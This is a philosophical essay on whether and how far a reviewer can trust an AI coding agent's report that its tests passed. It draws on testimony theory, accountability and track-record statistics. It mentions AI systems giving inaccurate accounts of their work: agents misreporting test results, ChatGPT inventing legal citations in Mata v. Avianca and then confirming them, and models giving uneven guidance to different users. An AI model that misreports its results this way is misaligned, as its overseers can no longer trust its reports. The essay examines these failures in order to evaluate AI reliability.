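Small children believe almost anything, and experience teaches them the exceptions. Reid used this as evidence against Hume, because if people trusted testimony on the grounds that experience had shown it to be reliable, trust should be weakest in infancy and grow with experience. Diller (2010), in *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity*, restates Reid's principle as a rule that people accept what others assert unless factors they have learned about override it. People who have learned different things may therefore respond differently to the same statement.

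A reductionist could accept all of this as psychology and still deny that the trust is justified. Anti-reductionists respond by comparing testimony with perception. Nobody proves that their eyes are reliable before believing what they see, and on this view whatever entitles people to rely on perception entitles them to rely on testimony too.

The comparison works best where both of Reid's principles apply, that listeners tend to believe and that speakers tend to tell the truth. A person reading an agent's report may be as inclined to believe as ever. But Reid attributed truthfulness to human nature, which gives no reason to expect it from a language model. Learning that a model wrote the report can therefore weaken the case for Reid's default of trust, even when the reader knows nothing against that model.

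### Coady on language and Burge on reason

Coady went further than Reid and argued that testimony could not turn out to be generally unreliable. He imagined a community of Martians whose reports bear no relation to the facts. To learn their language, a visitor would have to match their words to things. But if the Martians say "there is a tree" no more often when there is a tree than when there isn't, the visitor has no grounds for thinking that the words mean that. Martian children could not learn the language either. Coady concluded that people can share a language for making reports only if many of the reports are true, and that Hume was wrong to think we could have found no match between reports and facts.

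Coady's argument may well refute the idea that all testimony could be false, but it helps the reviewer very little. Enough truthful talk about trees and the weather would keep the words meaningful, even if speakers were wrong about everything that is hard to check. "All 412 tests passed" means what it does because of how a whole community uses those words, so one agent could misuse them every time without changing their meaning. Learning the author's identity only helps the reviewer judge whether this author is typical of the community, and doesn't affect Coady's argument.

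Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, offered a default that applies to individual statements. His acceptance principle (1993) is that a person is entitled to accept something that is presented as true and that they can understand, unless they have stronger reasons not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, reconstructs the argument for it as follows:

1. An intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, since producing one normally takes beliefs, intentions and the use of reasons.
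2. A rational source is a sign of truth, since being rational involves forming mostly true beliefs in normal conditions.
3. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth.

The obvious objection is that a rational speaker may have good reason to lie. Burge accepted that lying can serve the liar's interests, but claimed that reason also has the function of presenting the truth regardless of anyone's interests, so a liar is to that extent not fully rational. The hearer may therefore presume that the speaker's reason is working properly, unless there are special grounds to suspect a conflict of interest.

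Graham accepts the principle but doubts that it follows from the nature of reason, partly because something can have a function without usually fulfilling it. A rabbit's danger detection may keep the rabbit alive even if most of the alarms it raises are false. So even if presenting the truth is a function of reason, rational speakers might not do so reliably. Graham also points out that using reason to find the truth is different from using it to tell other people the truth. And people learn much of what they report through perception, which Burge later stopped regarding as necessarily reliable.

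These doubts matter more for AI systems than for people. If Burge's argument worked, it would cover any rational source, and Graham notes that the speaker could be human, "a Martian or an intelligent blob". A language model produces intelligible sentences, but that may not make it a rational source in Burge's sense. If Graham is right, however, the default may depend on contingent facts about human social life, so we can't assume that it extends to an author outside that life.

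On Burge's view, a reader is entitled to believe a text before learning who wrote it. A well-regarded name can strengthen that entitlement, and a name associated with false reports can defeat it. An unfamiliar name need not do either, unless it shows that the author is of an unfamiliar kind.

### The alien diary

Reductionists object that a default right to believe would license gullibility. It would entitle someone to believe a claim on an anonymous blog while knowing nothing for or against the blogger.

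The philosopher Jennifer Lackey sharpened the objection in *Learning from Words* (2008). In her example, Sam is walking in a forest when he sees someone drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her kind or her planet. The book seems to be a diary in English, and the first page describes tigers eating some of her people while they explored the Earth. Lackey stipulates that the entry is true and that the alien wrote it reliably. Sam has no evidence against it, so an anti-reductionist would apparently have to let him believe it.

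Lackey considers it plainly irrational for Sam to believe what he reads in the alien's book. For all Sam knows, the aliens regularly deceive one another. Their language might look just like English but use "not" to affirm things, or what looks like a diary might be their equivalent of science fiction. Sam knows roughly where the book came from and what kind of being wrote it, but that gives him no reason to believe it, because he has no idea whether such beings' statements tend to be true.

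Timothy Perrine, in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2014), replies that anti-reductionists can agree with Lackey about Sam. Their default gives way when a person has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a justification the person would otherwise have. Perrine argues that Sam has one. Sam has learned from a lifetime of human testimony how statements can go wrong. When the speaker is human, that experience also lets him dismiss the stranger possibilities. He can't dismiss them here, because he knows that the author isn't human and that he has no experience of alien testimony, so he ought to have doubts.

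Perrine varies the case to show that he hasn't simply adopted reductionism. In one version, Sam finds a similar diary without seeing who dropped it and has no reason to suspect an alien. In another, Sam is four years old and recognises an alien from television, but has not yet learned how testimony goes wrong. Perrine thinks that Sam can know what the diary tells him in both versions. So lack of evidence about the author is not enough to defeat the default. The adult Sam of the original case needs to doubt the diary because he also knows that the source is new and what might be wrong with it.

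In the first variation, oddly, the Sam who knows less about the author is better placed to believe the diary. Accurate information about its origin would reduce his justification without showing that anything in it was false. A reductionist could answer that this Sam does have evidence, because he takes the author to be human and relies on his experience of human diaries. I find that answer fairly persuasive for adults, but it doesn't work for the four-year-old.

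### What speaker and hearer each contribute

Lackey's own position is a form of dualism. According to Philosophy Now's review of *Learning from Words*, she thinks the debate became polarised because reductionists looked only at the hearer and anti-reductionists only at the speaker. On her view, the speaker must actually be a reliable reporter, and the hearer must have some positive reasons for accepting the report. Because the speaker's reliability is also required, the hearer's reasons can be weaker than a reductionist would demand, as long as they are good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational. The traveller's modest reasons probably meet this standard, but Sam's don't.

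Knowing the author's identity can help only with the hearer's part. The reviewer may be able to use it to find reasons for accepting a report, but it can't make the agent reliable. Suppose the reviewer finds that the same model version has done well elsewhere, but doesn't know that the new agent's test runner is broken. The reviewer has good reasons to accept the report, but on Lackey's view it still gives them no knowledge, even if all 412 tests happen to have passed. Only the people who build and configure the agent can make it reliable.

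### Smith on background beliefs

In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith (2023) challenges the anti-reductionist claim that a trustworthy speaker's word is enough by default to justify a belief. He argues that nobody ever forms a belief from a speaker's word alone. In one of his examples, a friend who knows baseball well says that a player is batting 0.350, and the hearer believes it at once. If she had said that the player had a perfect average for the season, the hearer would have wondered whether she was joking. The hearer relies on knowledge of baseball and of the friend in both cases, but notices it only when something conflicts with it.

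Smith adds that because hearers always combine a statement with background information, they can combine the two badly. He imagines someone buying a kitchen table from a friend, who says there is nothing wrong with it apart from a few scuffs. The friend is trustworthy and the buyer has good reasons to believe him, but if the buyer believes him because of a warm feeling towards him, the belief is unjustified. Philosophers would say that the buyer has propositional justification, meaning good grounds are available to him, but lacks doxastic justification, which requires holding the belief in the right way. A speaker's word is therefore not sufficient for doxastic justification. Smith concludes that anti-reductionists must modify or abandon their view, and leaves open which they should do.

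Modifying anti-reductionism to meet Smith's argument seems to require giving up little. Every belief must be formed properly, including those based on eyesight, and few people conclude that eyesight needs outside support. Smith also says explicitly that he doesn't require hearers to have further reasons, which is the main thing reductionists want. His argument refutes a strong wording of anti-reductionism but leaves the default largely intact.

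It is more useful as a warning about names. Knowing who wrote something can affect what readers believe without their noticing. A reviewer might have adequate evidence that an agent's reports are right 90% of the time, yet believe a particular report because a familiar product name and a green tick beside the signature feel reassuring. The evidence would justify fair confidence, but the reviewer's confidence would come from the name and the tick, and would probably have been just as high without the evidence.

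### What the reviewer should do with the first report

A global reductionist would tell the reviewer to rely on general experience with comparable AI systems. If there is little such experience, knowing who signed the report is not a substitute for it, and the reviewer shouldn't believe the report yet.

On Fricker's view, the reviewer needs specific reasons to trust this agent about test results, and separate reasons to trust its judgement that the change is safe. The reviewer should also watch for signs of trouble, such as a reported total that differs from the number of tests in the code.

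Reid and Burge would have the reviewer begin by accepting the agent's report, at least if their defaults cover this kind of source. But a reviewer who knows that agents sometimes misreport results, and has no experience of this one, is in something like Sam's position. On Perrine's reasoning, the reviewer should suspend belief until they can set those doubts aside. The resemblance is imperfect, because the reviewer knows that the report is in ordinary English, and also knows what test reports are for and how other models have behaved. The new agent falls somewhere between the passer-by and the alien, and experience with closely related agents would make its case more like the passer-by's.

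On Lackey's view, the reviewer could rationally rely on the report for fairly modest reasons, but the company should also test the agent before anyone has to rely on it. Smith's argument implies that the reviewer should also check what their confidence rests on. One way is to ask whether they would believe the same sentence from an agent with an unfamiliar name and an identical record.

All of these philosophers could agree that the reviewer should rerun the tests for a change to payment software, because even a default entitlement to believe the report may not be strong enough to justify releasing the change. They would disagree more about a low-stakes case in which a human contractor whom the reviewer has never met says that the tests passed. Burge would let the reviewer believe this without any evidence about the contractor. Fricker would want reasons, though it might be enough for her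 that the contractor had access to the code and would be embarrassed if someone else ran the tests and found failures.

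## Deciding whether an AI system's statement counts as testimony, and who answers for it

The contractor's word carries some weight because the contractor would have to answer for it. Whether the coding agent's report carries the same kind of weight depends partly on whether it is a statement someone has made to the reviewer or something closer to a gauge reading.

*Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) summarises the philosopher Ernest Sosa's view that people may trust their senses by default but need a rational basis for accepting what an instrument shows. They build that basis by using the instrument and finding it right. A driver with a new fuel gauge, for example, could put known amounts of petrol in the tank and compare the readings. If the agent's report is an instrument reading, the reviewer has no right to believe it until someone has tested the agent's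 reports in a similar way. If it is testimony, an anti-reductionist default such as Burge's might entitle the reviewer to believe it straight away, unless there is a reason for doubt. A reductionist reviewer wants evidence of reliability in both cases, so the classification matters much less to them.

### Instrument readings

Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, count beliefs formed from a chatbot's output as a type of instrumental belief, like those people form when they read a thermometer. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, defend a similar view with an example from the philosopher Robert Brandom. A parrot learns to squawk "That is red" whenever it sees something red. Someone who knows how reliable the parrot is can infer that something red is nearby. But the parrot has not committed itself to anything that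 follows from the sentence, such as that the object is coloured and isn't green. It works like a measuring device, and Sparrow and Flenady think AI systems do too.

Sparrow and Flenady acknowledge that a language model will readily infer "coloured" from "red", but reply that ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light or bear responsibility for failing to. An agent with tools can now act on its output, for example by blocking a release when a test fails. This weakens their point about action but does not affect their point about responsibility.

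Freiman objects that accounts of instruments deal with signs and indicators. They assess the gauge and the eyes of the person reading it, but do little to help assess the content of sentences. Petrol moves the needle of a fuel gauge, and the needle only ever indicates petrol. An agent can produce a sentence about anything, so nobody can calibrate it once and for all. Even the short test report would need two calibrations, one for its counts and one for its claim that the change is "safe to release". The reviewer could compare past counts with the test runner's records, but when a change is about to go live, there is no known measure of safety to check the claim against.

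### A third kind of source

Freiman proposes a separate category, technology-based beliefs, so that people can acknowledge that the source isn't human and still examine what the sentence states. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier called a device's output quasi-testimony, allowing that the device can assert things under some conditions but differs from a human speaker. Freiman later coined "AI-testimony". According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, this means output that states or implies a proposition, that no human was directly involved in producing, and that people experience much like human testimony.

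Bell mainly objects that a new category doesn't tell anyone when to believe the statements in it. The definition may also exclude cases that matter. Bell imagines a student who runs an essay question through several models and submits the answer she likes best. Her professor realises that a model wrote it, but still learns something about the Soviet media from it. Because a human selected the text, it may not count as AI-testimony. The reviewer could face the same situation if a developer ran the agent five times and forwarded the most reassuring report. Whatever the reviewer calls that report, it is weaker evidence than a single unselected one, and its signature wouldn't show that the developer had selected it.

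### Speakers, real or imagined

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that models like ChatGPT are speakers and thinkers in the full sense. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and then respond to arguments for explaining those observations away. When critics say that a model is "just autocomplete", Cappelen and Dever reply that being a basketball player doesn't make Michael Jordan just a basketball player. They also deny that strange mistakes show the absence of a mind, since small children make things up all the time and nobody doubts that they have minds.

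Others deny that the models are speakers at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that literal meaning requires intentions that the models lack. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Fricker, the local reductionist, has argued that AI systems cannot testify because they have no intention to communicate. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) argues on moral grounds that language models aren't cooperative speakers. On its account, cooperative speakers show their hearers respect by caring about getting things right for them, and those who show respect are owed it in return, but we don't owe language models that respect. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner), the wider dispute over whether the models have human-like capacities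 or only match patterns is still open.

The reviewer can probably leave the question open too. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the agent's sentence "All 412 tests passed" has no meaning, but the fact that the agent produced it could still be good evidence that the tests passed, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is evidence of temperature. If Cappelen and Dever are right, the reviewer may still have reason to doubt the sentence. They introduce language models as "philosophical aliens", and Sam had reason to doubt the alien's diary even though the alien could think and write.

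Bell presumes that AI systems do not testify, but recommends reasoning about them as if they did, without settling the question, much as a scientist studies a system through a model of it. The method works when the AI system shares the features that matter in the human case and no known difference interferes. For example, someone choosing between two experts who disagree would look at their records, their biases and what other experts think, and Bell argues that the same features bear on a choice between two AI systems.

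This seems right for records, but weighing agreement needs more care. Three engineers who separately conclude that a change is safe corroborate one another more than three agents running the same model version do, because the agents may all make the same mistake. Bell also lists human features that AI systems lack, including sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of being wrong. These features matter a great deal when someone gives their word, though hardly at all when the reviewer compares records.

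### Asking only about reliability

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set aside whether an AI system's statements count as testimony. On their view, an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, provided it reliably tracks the truth. DuVall's conclusions also point to reliability. DuVall argues that a language model can be a credible expert but not a credible ordinary testifier, and that users must establish expertise separately for each model and subject.

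People already treat AI output as testimony in many areas. Petruzella (2026) points out that they judge it true or false, challenge it, accept corrections from it and cite it, though they dismiss what the systems output about their own inner states. These habits don't show whether the output deserves belief. They can also mislead, because questioning a chatbot feels like cross-examining a witness. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court decisions it had supplied were real. It replied that they were, and the court later fined the lawyers for citing decisions that did not exist.

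### Magnus on judging a familiar source

If reliability is what matters, the reviewer needs a way to judge it. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* considers five strategies people use to judge claims they find online and argues that none of them works on chatbots. Its examples come from ChatGPT 3.5, which is now several generations old, and some of its arguments have held up better than others.

Magnus argues that we cannot rely on a chatbot as an authority because it has only a model of how people talk, with no independent connection to what they are talking about. In the *Mata* case, ChatGPT could not consult the legal databases it said it had checked. An agent in 2026 can query a database or run tests, and the results become part of the text it continues from. Magnus's objection now applies mainly to statements that an agent produces without using the relevant tool, which an overseer can identify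 from a good log.

Access to sources doesn't remove the problem, however. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) discusses an evaluation published in 2025 of three legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. The tools gave fabricated or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the queries, though newer versions may do better. Some of the faulty answers cited real cases that didn't support the point, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

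People also judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the facts along with the vocabulary. A model trained on expert prose picks up the style whether or not its content is right. This argument still holds, and may get stronger as models improve, because a better model's remaining errors come in equally polished prose.

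An overseer can still reject absurd claims by checking whether they are plausible. Magnus thinks this check cannot justify accepting a plausible claim, because that depends on someone having seriously asserted it, and a chatbot's output doesn't distinguish assertion from guesswork. That last point now overstates models' limits, since some of their expressions of uncertainty are informative. But Marchal and colleagues report that models still often confuse established fact with inference and speculation, and tend to be overconfident.

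A reader can also test a source on what they already know and then trust it a little beyond that. This makes sense for an ordinary source because it would be an odd coincidence if its knowledge ended exactly where the reader's did. But ChatGPT could explain the philosophical problem of inductive risk quite well and then go badly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, once producing the claim that it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Karnatak and colleagues describe the same unevenness in more recent systems. Magnus adds that reliability figures soon go out of date because companies keep altering their chatbots. Provenance helps here because, if the signed report names the exact version and configuration, the reviewer can at least collect figures for that configuration on this kind of task.

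Finally, a reader can consult several sources. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and wonders why anyone who also consults traditional sources would need the chatbot. The reviewer has good reason to use the agent anyway, because it wrote the code as well as the report, and rerunning 412 tests takes far less work than writing the change.

Magnus concludes that people should trust chatbots only for reasons they can explain clearly, but doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can never be trusted. The reviewer may have such a reason for believing the count if separate software recorded it. It is harder to give one for believing "safe to release".

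### The assurance view

All of this treats the report as evidence. The philosophers Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think this leaves out something important. On their assurance view, a speaker who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth, and in doing so gives you a reason to believe it. Moran compares this to giving a guarantee, and Hinchman describes telling as an invitation to trust. Overhearing a colleague mutter that the tests pass gives you evidence of what she thinks. If she tells you so directly, she also gives you her word, and you can complain if she was careless.

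Jennifer Lackey objected that an eavesdropper seems to have as much reason to believe the colleague as her intended listener does. The eavesdropper cannot complain afterwards, but hears the same words from the same competent speaker. This is a serious difficulty for the assurance view. It suggests that the colleague's guarantee affects who may hold her to account, but makes her statement more likely to be true only if giving it makes her more careful, which benefits the eavesdropper too.

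Drawing on Brandom, Sparrow and Flenady reach a view similar to Moran's. They argue that asserting something is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and that machines cannot be responsible for anything. A machine's output is therefore not in itself a reason for belief, and a human has to vouch for it. They call this the testimony gap. The conclusion seems overstated, because they also accept that someone who has observed a machine's outputs tracking some phenomenon can form beliefs on that basis. A safer conclusion is that nobody has yet vouched for an agent's report when it arrives.

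### Who could vouch for the report

The agent itself is a poor candidate to answer for what it says. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who say that to hold an AI system to its assertions through loss of credibility, people would have to keep track of its credibility, the system would have to be sensitive to this, and losing credibility would have to be bad for it. They argue that the chatbots they considered fail the last condition because they have no interests. An agent that falsely reports a clean run can produce an apology without being any worse off.

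Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy for the people behind it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, for example, hold that it speaks for the engineers who designed it. Löhr objects with an imaginary assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells the owner that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to blame Amazon, because the company could not predict or control that statement and had warned that the product would make mistakes while it learned. Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to chatbots or deny that they speak, and prefers the former.

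Löhr's argument depends heavily on the product changing after its maker sells it. But the payments company runs a fixed model version with a system prompt it wrote and tools it installed. The company might still be surprised by a particular false sentence, but it chose to send the agent's reports to a reviewer who would act on them, and it can answer for that choice.

The developer and the deployer can reasonably answer for different things. The developer can vouch for what it has tested, such as how often this version misstates the results of its tools, but it knows nothing about the payments company's test runner. The payments company, as the deployer, can vouch for the whole configuration. Neither has vouched for this sentence, since the automatic signature shows only which company to complain to. If a manager had compared the report with the test runner's log and then added her own signature,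 she would have given the reviewer assurance.

Sparrow and Flenady think that whoever vouches for a machine should be suitably qualified and placed, and should usually have some way of telling whether it is working properly. If someone challenges a claim the machine produced, pointing to the machine may excuse the person who vouched for the claim, but it doesn't justify the claim. They also warn that it may be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they had no means of checking. If the company makes one reviewer approve 200 reports a day, with no time to rerun any tests, the approvals give it someone to blame for errors but very little assurance that the reports are correct.

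### When answerability is a reason to believe

Knowing who is answerable for a statement is different from having a reason to believe it. A customer might know which company would be liable if a report were false and still have no idea whether it is true. But liability can give the customer some reason to believe the report if it makes errors expensive for a company that can prevent them.

Suppose a vendor sells a coding agent and promises to pay £10,000 for every false report of a clean run that a customer discovers. In this invented case, 2% of such reports are false and customers discover half of those. The vendor should expect to pay

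0.02 × 0.5 × £10,000 = £100 per report.

If independently rerunning the tests costs £20 and catches nearly every false report, the vendor will save money by doing it each time. If the contract caps the payment at £500, the vendor's expected cost is only £5 per report, so letting errors through is cheaper. The customer knows whom to claim against under either contract, but only the first gives much reason to believe the reports.

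A customer can also take the offer itself as some evidence that the vendor has found its agent reliable. A vendor whose agent is wrong once in a thousand reports could make the £10,000 promise at an expected cost of £5 per report, whereas one whose agent has a 2% error rate would face the full £100. The evidence is weaker if the vendor is overconfident or might go out of business before anyone makes a claim.

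In the same calculation, the vendor could cut its expected payments to £50 by halving its errors or by halving the share of them that customers discover. Liability is therefore better evidence of accuracy when the vendor has no control over how errors are discovered.

Reputation similarly gives a company a reason to get test counts right if customers rerun the tests and talk to one another. It gives the company less reason to get the claim "safe to release" right, because any damage may not appear for months and may have several possible causes.

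### Two accounts of trustworthiness from 2026

Marchal and colleagues say that a trustworthy AI agent needs three properties. It must be demonstrably competent, by which they mean that it passes agreed thresholds in each field before wide deployment and stays accurate as facts change. Its claims must be falsifiable, so it should supply an audit trail of its evidence and tools and state what would overturn its conclusion. It must also behave as an intellectually virtuous person would, by being truthful, admitting the limits of its knowledge and revising its beliefs. They judge this last property by behaviour and make no assumption about the agent's inner states.

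Marchal and colleagues add that trustworthiness comes partly from institutions. Human experts are more credible because they work under peer review, with rewards for truthfulness and penalties for dishonesty. For AI agents, Marchal and colleagues propose new institutions and secure credentials that could identify an agent's owner, model version and main training data. These credentials would help people trace errors to someone answerable, but would improve accuracy only if somebody checked the work and acted on the findings.

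Karnatak and colleagues, writing in August 2026, start from the individual user. They derive their account from two features that philosophers look for in a human source: competence and orientation to the audience, which means being responsive to what the people relying on it need. They treat trustworthiness as a relation between a system and a particular user, so one report could give adequate grounds to a reviewer who can open the test log and inadequate grounds to one who can't. A system must meet three conditions:

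1. Epistemic humility: it communicates the limits of its competence in a form the user can act on.
2. Epistemic access: the user can inspect, question and contest the basis of an output.
3. Resistance to epistemic injustice: the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing another. Karnatak and colleagues find two failures of humility in the *Mata* case, one when ChatGPT produced the fictitious decisions without any warning and another when it confirmed them. A test of only its first answers would have missed the second failure. For the third condition, they cite IatroBench, a set of medical test cases in which models gave fuller guidance to users who appeared to be doctors than to patients asking about the same clinical facts.

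They say that earlier accounts, including that of Marchal and colleagues, do not focus on whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. The two accounts overlap more than this suggests, since an audit trail is also a means of access. But the payments company could use the earlier account when deciding which agents to deploy and what records to keep, while the later one is closer to the reviewer's problem with a single report.

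The claim that all three later conditions are necessary is hard to accept without qualification. An agent might give junior staff less help than senior staff and still report test counts accurately, and a reviewer who could open the test runner's log would have good grounds to believe the figure of 412. Karnatak and colleagues allow the required level of each condition to vary with the context. This makes the claim easier to accept, but someone must still decide what level a test report requires. They acknowledge that they offer principles but no validated way to measure them.

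## Working out what a known author's track record supports

A reviewer who knows which agent wrote a test report can look up how often that agent's earlier reports were right. The agent's name affects what the reviewer should believe mainly by leading to this record, though it can matter in other ways, such as by showing who would face consequences for an error. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes a passer-by who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether you should believe it depends partly on whether the speaker is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old, because you already have evidence about what each is in a position to know. Goldman thinks this holds whether or not people have a default right to believe what others tell them.

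### What authentication adds

Let *a* be the probability that the named agent really wrote the report. Let *r*₁ be the probability that the report is true if that agent wrote it, and *r*₀ the probability that it is true if someone else did. A true report comes either from the agent, with probability *a*·*r*₁, or from someone else, with probability (1 − *a*)·*r*₀. Adding these gives

credibility = *a*·*r*₁ + (1 − *a*)·*r*₀.

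The earlier figure of 89.2% for a report with a 2% chance of forgery came from this sum. If *r*₁ is 0.9 and *r*₀ is 0.5, a reviewer who is 70% sure of the author should be 78% confident in the report. A signature check that makes the reviewer 99% sure of the author raises that confidence to about 90%. Each extra percentage point of certainty about the author adds *r*₁ − *r*₀ percentage points of confidence in the report, which is 0.4 in this case. Becoming more certain of the author can never raise confidence in the report above *r*₁. If *r*₁ equals *r*₀, authentication adds nothing, and if the named agent is less reliable than whoever else might have written the report, confirming its authorship should lower the reviewer's confidence.

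The formula assumes that a single author wrote the whole statement and nobody altered it. It also needs a realistic *r*₀, which depends on who is likely to forge a report. A report forged by a contractor in a hurry might be right half the time. An attacker who wants faulty code released would forge a clean report precisely when the tests fail, so *r*₀ might be 0.05. The same signature check would then raise credibility from 64.5% to 89%, about twice the gain in the contractor's case. The value of *a* should reflect the content as well as the signature, since a report that is very out of character is some evidence of forgery.

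None of this supplies *r*₁, which the reviewer has to estimate from the agent's record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company has rerun the tests behind 300 of the agent's reports of a clean run, and every report was right. If the agent's true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of 300 correct reports in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1% that chance is 4.9%, and at higher rates it is smaller. The reviewer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. In general, solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit very close to 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

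*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or complications from keyhole operations. It looked at published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injury to a major blood vessel. Those results were still compatible with such outcomes in up to 4 of every 1,000 operations for the largest series, and up to 12 of every 100 for the smallest.

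Rare errors take many trials to rule out. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), ruling out an error rate of 1% at this standard takes 299 clean trials, compared with 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for one in 10,000. AdvBench, a widely used set of prompts for testing whether models give harmful answers, has 520 prompts. A model that gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time would have a 59% chance of passing all of them.

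A record with one error can still support the lower of two possible error rates. Suppose the reviewer has checked 520 of an agent's reports and is trying to decide whether its error rate is 1% or 0.5%. A 1% rate would produce about five errors, so finding only one favours the 0.5% rate by a factor of nearly seven, on Kaur's figures. Finding none favours it by a factor of nearly 14. If the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%, one error favours the higher rate, and does so more strongly than a clean record would have favoured the lower one.

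These calculations treat the checked outputs as independent, which they often aren't. If the 300 reports cover only 12 code changes, with 25 reports on each, the author's understanding of one change could affect the accuracy of all 25 reports on it. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With *ρ* at 0.1, the 300 reports provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and as a rough guide they rule out only error rates above 3.4%.

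It also matters whether a track record counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the document Anthropic published about its early model Claude 2, which reported harmful-leaning responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, and nobody outside the company can work out what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful. Users would want to know that share, because responses are what they receive.

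An error rate for single outputs may also understate the risk from many. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 63% chance of making at least one false report in 100. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work through a harder case, in which testers want to know whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several steps. In their example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than in the test, which the record cannot establish.

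### Bayesian estimates and the prior

The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above 1% would produce 300 clean reports less than 5% of the time. The probability that this agent's error rate is below 1% also depends on what the reviewer had reason to think before seeing the record, so it need not be 95%.

A Bayesian estimate includes this earlier opinion explicitly, as a prior that assigns a probability to each possible error rate. The reviewer then updates the prior on the record. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With this prior, if *s* of *n* checked reports were right, the probability that the next one is right is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For 300 out of 300 this is 99.67%, and there is a 95% probability that the error rate is below 0.99%, which is almost exactly the rule-of-three limit.

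*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this method for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The more common method estimates the margin of error from the formula √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the observed share of right answers. For a perfect score, such as 20 right answers out of 20, the formula gives zero, which would mean the model is certain never to err.

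When a track record is short, the conclusion can depend mostly on the reviewer's prior. Suppose that any agent is either sound, with an error rate of 0.1%, or flawed, with an error rate of 5%, and that the reviewer has seen 50 clean reports. A reviewer who initially put the chance that the agent was flawed at 10% should now put it at 0.9%. One who started at 50% should now put it at 7.5%, and one who started at 90% should still put it at 42%. After 300 clean reports, all three should be practically certain that the agent is sound. But 300 clean reports would barely help them tell an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.01%, so their conclusions about that would still depend mostly on their priors.

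Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, asked how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they are as safe as human drivers. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million, while one who was 10% confident of this would need 476 million. A record of 100 million miles without a fatality would therefore be enough for the first assessor but far too short for the second.

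Zhao and colleagues ask assessors to state only a belief they can defend, such as how confident they are that the design goal has been met. They then use whichever prior consistent with that belief is least favourable to the car. This prevents a mathematically convenient prior from adding unjustified optimism, but the stated belief still needs evidence. That evidence might come from formal checks on a simple emergency-stop system for the cars, or from the records of closely related agents for the coding agent.

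*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises later work in this tradition. That work combines such estimates with staged deployment, where operators limit the system's exposure at first and extend it as the clean record grows. The payments company could do the same by initially letting a new agent's reports count only towards the release of minor changes.

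### Reports of improbable things

How far a track record supports a report also depends on what the report claims. Suppose the company uses another agent to look for backdoors in code changes, and one change in 1,000 contains a backdoor. The agent is right 99% of the time, both when there is a backdoor and when there isn't. In 100,000 changes there are 100 backdoors, and the agent reports 99 of them. It also wrongly reports a backdoor in 999 of the 99,900 changes without one. Of its 1,098 reports of a backdoor, only 99 are true, or about 9%. When the same agent reports that a change has no backdoor, it is wrong only about once in 99,000 times.

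For a report of a backdoor, *r*₁ in the credibility formula is therefore 0.09, not 0.99, and no signature can raise the report's credibility above 0.09. The report still justifies a closer look, because it makes a backdoor 90 times as likely as before.

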